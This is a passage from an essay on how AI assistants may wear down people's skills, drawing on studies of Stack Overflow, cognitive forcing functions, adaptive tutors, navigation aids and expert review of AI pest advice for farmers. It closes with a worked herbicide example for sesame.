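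But weekly posts on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Many newcomers found the site unfriendly. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into obstacles such as being closed or getting no reply. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) treats AI as having sped up the decline, not as its only cause. This seems right, because unfriendly moderation can explain why people were ready to leave but not why so many left just after ChatGPT appeared.

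Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, on matters such as law and money, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because the communities had been growing at different rates. They argue that researchers who compare Stack Overflow with other websites could mistake problems specific to Stack Overflow for an effect of AI.

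This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI had a large effect, since questions fell by a further 92% between 2022 and 2025. The Reddit result also comes mainly from early in ChatGPT's spread, but it suggests that people don't always stop asking one another for help when AI can answer. Ibrahim and Zaki report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers either.

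Easy questions disappeared fastest from Stack Overflow. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of questions, mainly about Python. Over three years, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge is surviving, but the total number of questions also shrank sharply. If the sample's shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell by nearly 90%, from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025.

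A smaller site for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform, began losing its experts too early for chatbots to have been the cause. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the site's most highly rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. Questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. A community whose experts are already leaving has fewer of them to rely on if AI later fails.

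None of these figures shows that programmers know less. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. Programmers may be solving as many problems as before, but others can no longer learn from the solutions. Farmers have some protection against this, because a neighbour can see a healthy field from the road even if its owner never says how she treated it.

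### What has happened in real communities

Researchers have seen several parts of the process, but in different communities and often without AI:

| Step | Evidence from a real community |
|---|---|
| Many people lose the same tool at once | American farmers during the 2024 solar storm |
| People can't tell good choices from bad ones | Warangal's cotton growers, because of a confusing seed market and not an adviser |
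| A group forgets how to do its work | AccComp's accountants, who relearned much of it in about two years |
| People share less knowledge in public | Stack Overflow, though the size of AI's role is disputed |
| People stay with AI after it becomes worse than their old skill | None; only modelled |
| Shared knowledge shrinks until decisions get worse | None; only modelled |

The last two would be hard to recognise if they happened. Farmers who had relied on an assistant for twenty years could compare this year's harvest with last year's, but not with the harvest they would have had if they had kept their skills.

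## How assistants can be designed to keep people competent

When an assistant makes every decision, its users get no practice at making them. Designers can leave some of the work to users, for example by having them answer first or by giving them hints, but this takes time and users may switch to an easier tool. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly in a single session and never with farmers.

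### Answering before seeing the advice

Penda's clinicians in Nairobi write down their own decision before the AI comments on it. Researchers call such a requirement a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

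In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Its suggestion either appeared at once with an explanation or appeared only after participants had answered, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if it appeared at once and 48% of the time if there was an extra step. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time without the extra step and 27% of the time with it. People without any AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so the extra step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

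Across all the meals, people were about equally accurate with the extra step (57%) and without it (56%). This implies that the extra step made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. Catching more of the AI's errors is worth that loss for herbicides, where bad advice can kill a crop, but not where mistakes do little harm.

Results did not differ significantly between answering first, waiting and clicking, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first. It also did not test what people could do later without the AI. Participants found the versions with an extra step more complex, though they did not trust or like them significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, however, describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome. Charging for help, as in the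 logic-puzzle study, also makes people ask for it less, but a price would be hardest on the poorest farmers.

### Explaining a likely mistake

Most AI explanations justify the AI's choice without addressing what the user was thinking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with the mistake a person would probably make.

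Their 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants both muscle and flexibility. Many people would choose resistance training for her, so the contrastive explanation accepted that this may build more muscle but pointed out that Pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with their group's kind of help, then five more alone:

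| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |

The most useful result is the last group's eight-point lead over people given ordinary explanations. The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI but did not apply this rule to those without it.

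Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not improve learning here, and it made people feel less competent and less in control, presumably because it is discouraging to make a choice and then read why the AI's was better. No kind of explanation made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice, perhaps because when the AI was wrong, the alternative it discussed was even worse. A farmer could learn a lot from such an assistant and still follow its worst advice.

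Contrastive explanations take users little time because they cover only where two answers differ. Developers do most of the work, since they have to know which mistakes people make. To identify these, Buçinca and colleagues used choices that other people had made without help. For farming, extension agents could probably list the usual confusions, such as mistaking a nutrient shortage for a disease. Nobody knows whether the gain would last until the next season, because the researchers tested people only in the same session.

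### Giving less help as people improve

Teachers often help a learner less as she improves, which education researchers call fading. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, compared three AI tutors by having 131 adults each do three programming tasks, one with each tutor.

One tutor did whatever the learner asked, and another asked questions until the learner gave up. The third began by naming a decision the learner had to make, such as whether to apply a surcharge before or after a discount, and telling her where to look. If she didn't use that hint, it gave a narrower one, then a comparable case, and finally the answer to that one decision. Once she made progress, it went back to giving the lightest kind of hint.

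| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Adjusts its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which it gave the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

The adjusting tutor wrote more code than the one that answered on request (25 lines a session compared with 15), but it asked learners to make decisions first, which took more than three times as many messages. The analysis included only people who completed all three tasks, so it may understate how frustrating the tutors were. Hou and colleagues did not test whether anyone remembered more afterwards.

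Gradually reducing help over months would be harder, because the assistant has to judge when someone is ready for less. A farmer who stops asking about armyworm may have learned to deal with it, or she may not have had any this year. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that human teachers also have difficulty judging when to reduce help.

Some commercial chatbots now have study modes, which offer hints and questions instead of immediate answers. The evidence from similar tools in schools and universities is modest. Turkish pupils who practised with an AI tutor that gave hints learned no more than those who used a textbook. Hou and colleagues cite a similar study of programming, in which neither an unrestricted assistant nor a tutor barred from writing code increased learning. They also cite research in which half of 885 students switched off the optional limits on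 their AI teaching assistant. An optional study mode may therefore help mainly people who already want to study, since someone with an urgent problem, such as a farmer with caterpillars in her maize, has good reason to switch it off.

### Directions that teach the route

Navigation aids can teach people a route without slowing them down. In *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* (Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss, 2017), 46 drivers followed spoken directions through a simulated city. Some heard "Please turn right at the next intersection." Others heard a landmark named and described, as in "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." A third group's directions also mentioned each driver's favourite films, books or food.

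The drivers then repeated the route, which had seven turning points, without directions. Those who had heard standard directions made 4.9 errors on average, compared with 2.3 for the landmark group and 1.5 for the group with personal references. Landmarks did not make the drive significantly more demanding or the driving worse. But the procedure took less than an hour, and drivers who remember one route may be no better at learning the next. Liu, Singh and Lin (2022) found that people also drew better maps after exploring a virtual environment where the outlines of distant landmarks were always visible (*Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning*).

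*Rethinking GPS navigation* (Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues, 2021) tested an app that played a sound that seemed to come from the walker's destination, leaving people to choose their own way across Microsoft's campus. Newcomers who used it could later point to the places they had visited with an average error of 17 degrees, compared with 37 degrees for newcomers who had followed turn-by-turn directions. Both groups walked about the same distance. People who already knew the campus gained no clear benefit. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which had developed the app.

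Letting people choose their own route is safer on a campus, where a wrong turn delays them by a few minutes, than on the sea ice around Igloolik.

An assistant that identifies a pest for a farmer could also tell her which marks on the leaf point to that pest. This would add a sentence to the answer without delaying the spraying. Maize growers in Nepal learned to use a similar visible cue, counting leaves to time fertiliser.

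### Practice and tests without the assistant

People can also stay in practice by working without the assistant at set times, which is the idea behind recency rules for pilots. If a farmer is right 80% of the time with the assistant and 70% without it, diagnosing one problem in ten alone would lower her overall accuracy by only one percentage point. She could avoid most of that loss by writing down her own diagnosis and then checking it with the assistant before she sprays.

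A farmer may face only a handful of pest problems a season, so practicing on one in ten could mean practicing once every other year. Photographs of other farmers' crops would give her more practice at identifying pests, though not at finding them in a field.

The assistant could also test her. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace training tool that withdraws help when a learner starts an independent attempt at a new task. A farming service could similarly ask farmers to identify known problems in ten photographs without help. One farmer's score would reveal little, since someone who is right 70% of the time will usually score from four to nine. But if 1,000 farmers took the test each season, the service could detect a fall of a few percentage points across the group.

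It makes sense to run such tests before making an assistant more demanding, because people do not always lose skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards.

### Experts who check the advice

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in Ghana that has extension officers check AI advice on pests. When a farmer reports a problem, the software drafts advice and compares it with a database of registered pesticides. A local officer can edit the draft before the farmer sees it.

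During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts and changed the substance of 19 (14%). In 16 of these, they added or corrected details about pesticides, such as how much to mix in a knapsack sprayer. They changed safety advice in nine and advice on inspecting or weeding the field in nine. The officers may have accepted the other 116 because the drafts were good or because they did not look closely. Planting a few errors in the drafts would have helped to show which. An automatic checker flagged only 16 of the 19, so relying on it alone would have left three unflagged.

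Each officer supported 1,481 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one question a week and each check took three minutes, an officer would spend 74 hours a week checking. Pezego reduces this work by reusing approved answers when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the cases are otherwise similar. In a simulation, it reused answers for 60% of reports, which would still leave about 30 hours of checking a week. Reuse could also spread one officer's mistake to many farmers.

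Li and colleagues surveyed 36 farmers who had used the app. The farmers trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked it, and most thought it had saved most of their crop. The survey did not test what they had learned. Expert review can protect a farmer from bad advice, but it gives her no extra practice and perhaps less reason to check the advice herself.

Precision Development's *AI in Digital Advisory Generation* describes a similar arrangement for coffee growers in India, in which AI drafts recorded messages and agronomists oversee them. The organisation hopes to write for thousands of small groups of farmers instead of tens of large ones. Each message should fit its listeners better, but the agronomists could have about a hundred times as many messages to check. In early results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-generated calls than of the human ones. The organisation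 plans to measure how much farmers remember.

### Reporting and learning together

Experts also need to hear what happened after a farmer followed the advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025) found that FarmerChat leans towards one-way communication with individual farmers, and recommends better ways for farmers to respond. A useful report would include the crop, product, dose, weather and result, because vague reports can hide a recurring problem, as they did in aviation. Farmers should also be able to report near misses. To fill in such a report, a farmer has to look closely at what happened when she followed the advice, which might keep her in practice at judging it.

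Farmer field schools build this kind of observation into group work. Members meet in a field during the season, examine the crop, compare treatments side by side and discuss what to do. They learn from the crop and from each other, and can learn more from several plots than from one farmer's harvest. A group that uses an AI assistant could agree on its own diagnosis before asking for the assistant's.

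Results from related programmes, such as the training in Nepal and the extension programme in Uganda, are encouraging but indirect, because neither shows that a group could later diagnose an unfamiliar pest. Meetings also take far more time than using an app. Two hours a week for 15 weeks would take each member 30 hours.

### What to spray on sesame

Suppose a farmer asks an assistant what to spray on the weeds in her sesame. A bare instruction might be:

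> Mix haloxyfop-P with fomesafen and spray the whole field.

This is essentially the plan that killed Wu's crop in China, and a correct instruction would have looked just as convincing. A more careful reply might be:

> Are the weeds mostly grasses, or do they have broad leaves? Sesame has broad leaves too, so a product that kills broadleaved weeds may also kill your crop. Fomesafen certainly would if you sprayed it over the field. I'd look for a product whose label names both sesame and your weeds, and spray one strip first. Once the weeds in that strip are dying, you can spray the rest if the sesame there is still healthy.

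The farmer now has to look at her weeds, and she learns a reason that she can apply to other crops. That reason has exceptions, since farmers use fomesafen among soybeans, which also have broad leaves, so she still needs the label. The strip gives her a chance to find out if the assistant was wrong.

She could listen to this reply in about half a minute. Walking out to identify the weeds might take 20 minutes, and spraying a strip and washing the sprayer another hour. She might then wait several days while the weeds grow, and rain could prevent her from spraying.

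Wu lost about 150,000 yuan on ten hectares. If one in 1,000 AI answers about herbicides would kill the crop, and spraying a test strip first always revealed the danger, testing would save a farmer like him 150 yuan on average. On half a hectare it would save 7.5 yuan, which may be less than the farmer's time is worth. But a family that could not survive the loss of its crop should consider more than the average saving. The risk also varies, so testing is more worthwhile for a new chemical than for one the farmer has used on the same crop for years.

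Giving only the correct instruction is better if the farmer has already described the weeds and used the product safely on sesame, or if waiting would do more damage than the test could prevent. Even then, the assistant should include any warning that could save the crop, such as the sentence about fomesafen, which takes only a few seconds.

Software could prevent some of these mistakes without any effort from the farmer by checking each crop and chemical against a register of approved uses. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a language model alone followed the pesticide rules in 62% of cases and the full Pezego system did so in 94%, as scored by an automatic judge.

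### When the extra effort is not worth it

An assistant that demands effort to keep people in practice can do more harm than the loss of skill it prevents, if the effort drives them away. Suppose again that a farmer is right 80% of the time with an assistant, 70% on her own while in practice and 60% once out of practice, and that the assistant is unavailable one time in ten. With an effortless assistant that lets her skill fade, she is right 78% of the time overall. With one that keeps her in practice, she is right 79% of the time, but only if she continues to use it. If more than one farmer in nine stops using it and decides alone, the group does worse than with the effortless assistant.

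The answer changes if farmers also use their skill to catch the assistant's mistakes. If losing that skill reduced their accuracy with the assistant from 80% to 70%, the effortless version would average only 69%, and the demanding version would be better no matter how many farmers stopped using it. Designers therefore need to know how often users correct the assistant before deciding how much effort to ask of them.

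Poor farmers often have the least time and money to spare for extra steps. A third of the surveyed users in Kenya and Bihar already found the information hard to understand, and a series of questions could make it harder. Warnings, contrastive explanations and visible signs take little of users' time or money, so developers should probably try those first and reserve test strips for dangerous or unfamiliar choices.

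Some skills are not worth practising. A farmer loses little by forgetting a dilution rate that is printed on every bottle. She has more reason to remember what spray damage looks like, so that she can notice a bad recommendation before she treats another field. A skill is also more worth practising if it takes seasons to relearn or few neighbours still have it.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. A few farmers who decide without the AI adviser can expose its large errors. Their neighbours benefit from this and could reasonably compensate them for the extra crops they lose.

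Developers currently largely decide which skills people practise, because they choose how an assistant normally replies, and they have little commercial reason to make users less dependent on it. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, argue that farming communities should help design these tools and need to understand the tools' limits to do so. This seems right for knowledge that a village shares, because farmers know better than a software company which skills took them years to learn.

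But a village should let each farmer choose how much practice she wants, because an elder may value a skill that a young farmer with a second job would gladly give up. Regulators should still set minimum standards where mistakes can harm other people, as they do for pilots. A farmer would do better to choose before the season starts, because almost anyone would ask for the quick answer in the middle of an outbreak. Whatever she chooses, the assistant should warn her when a spray could kill her crop.
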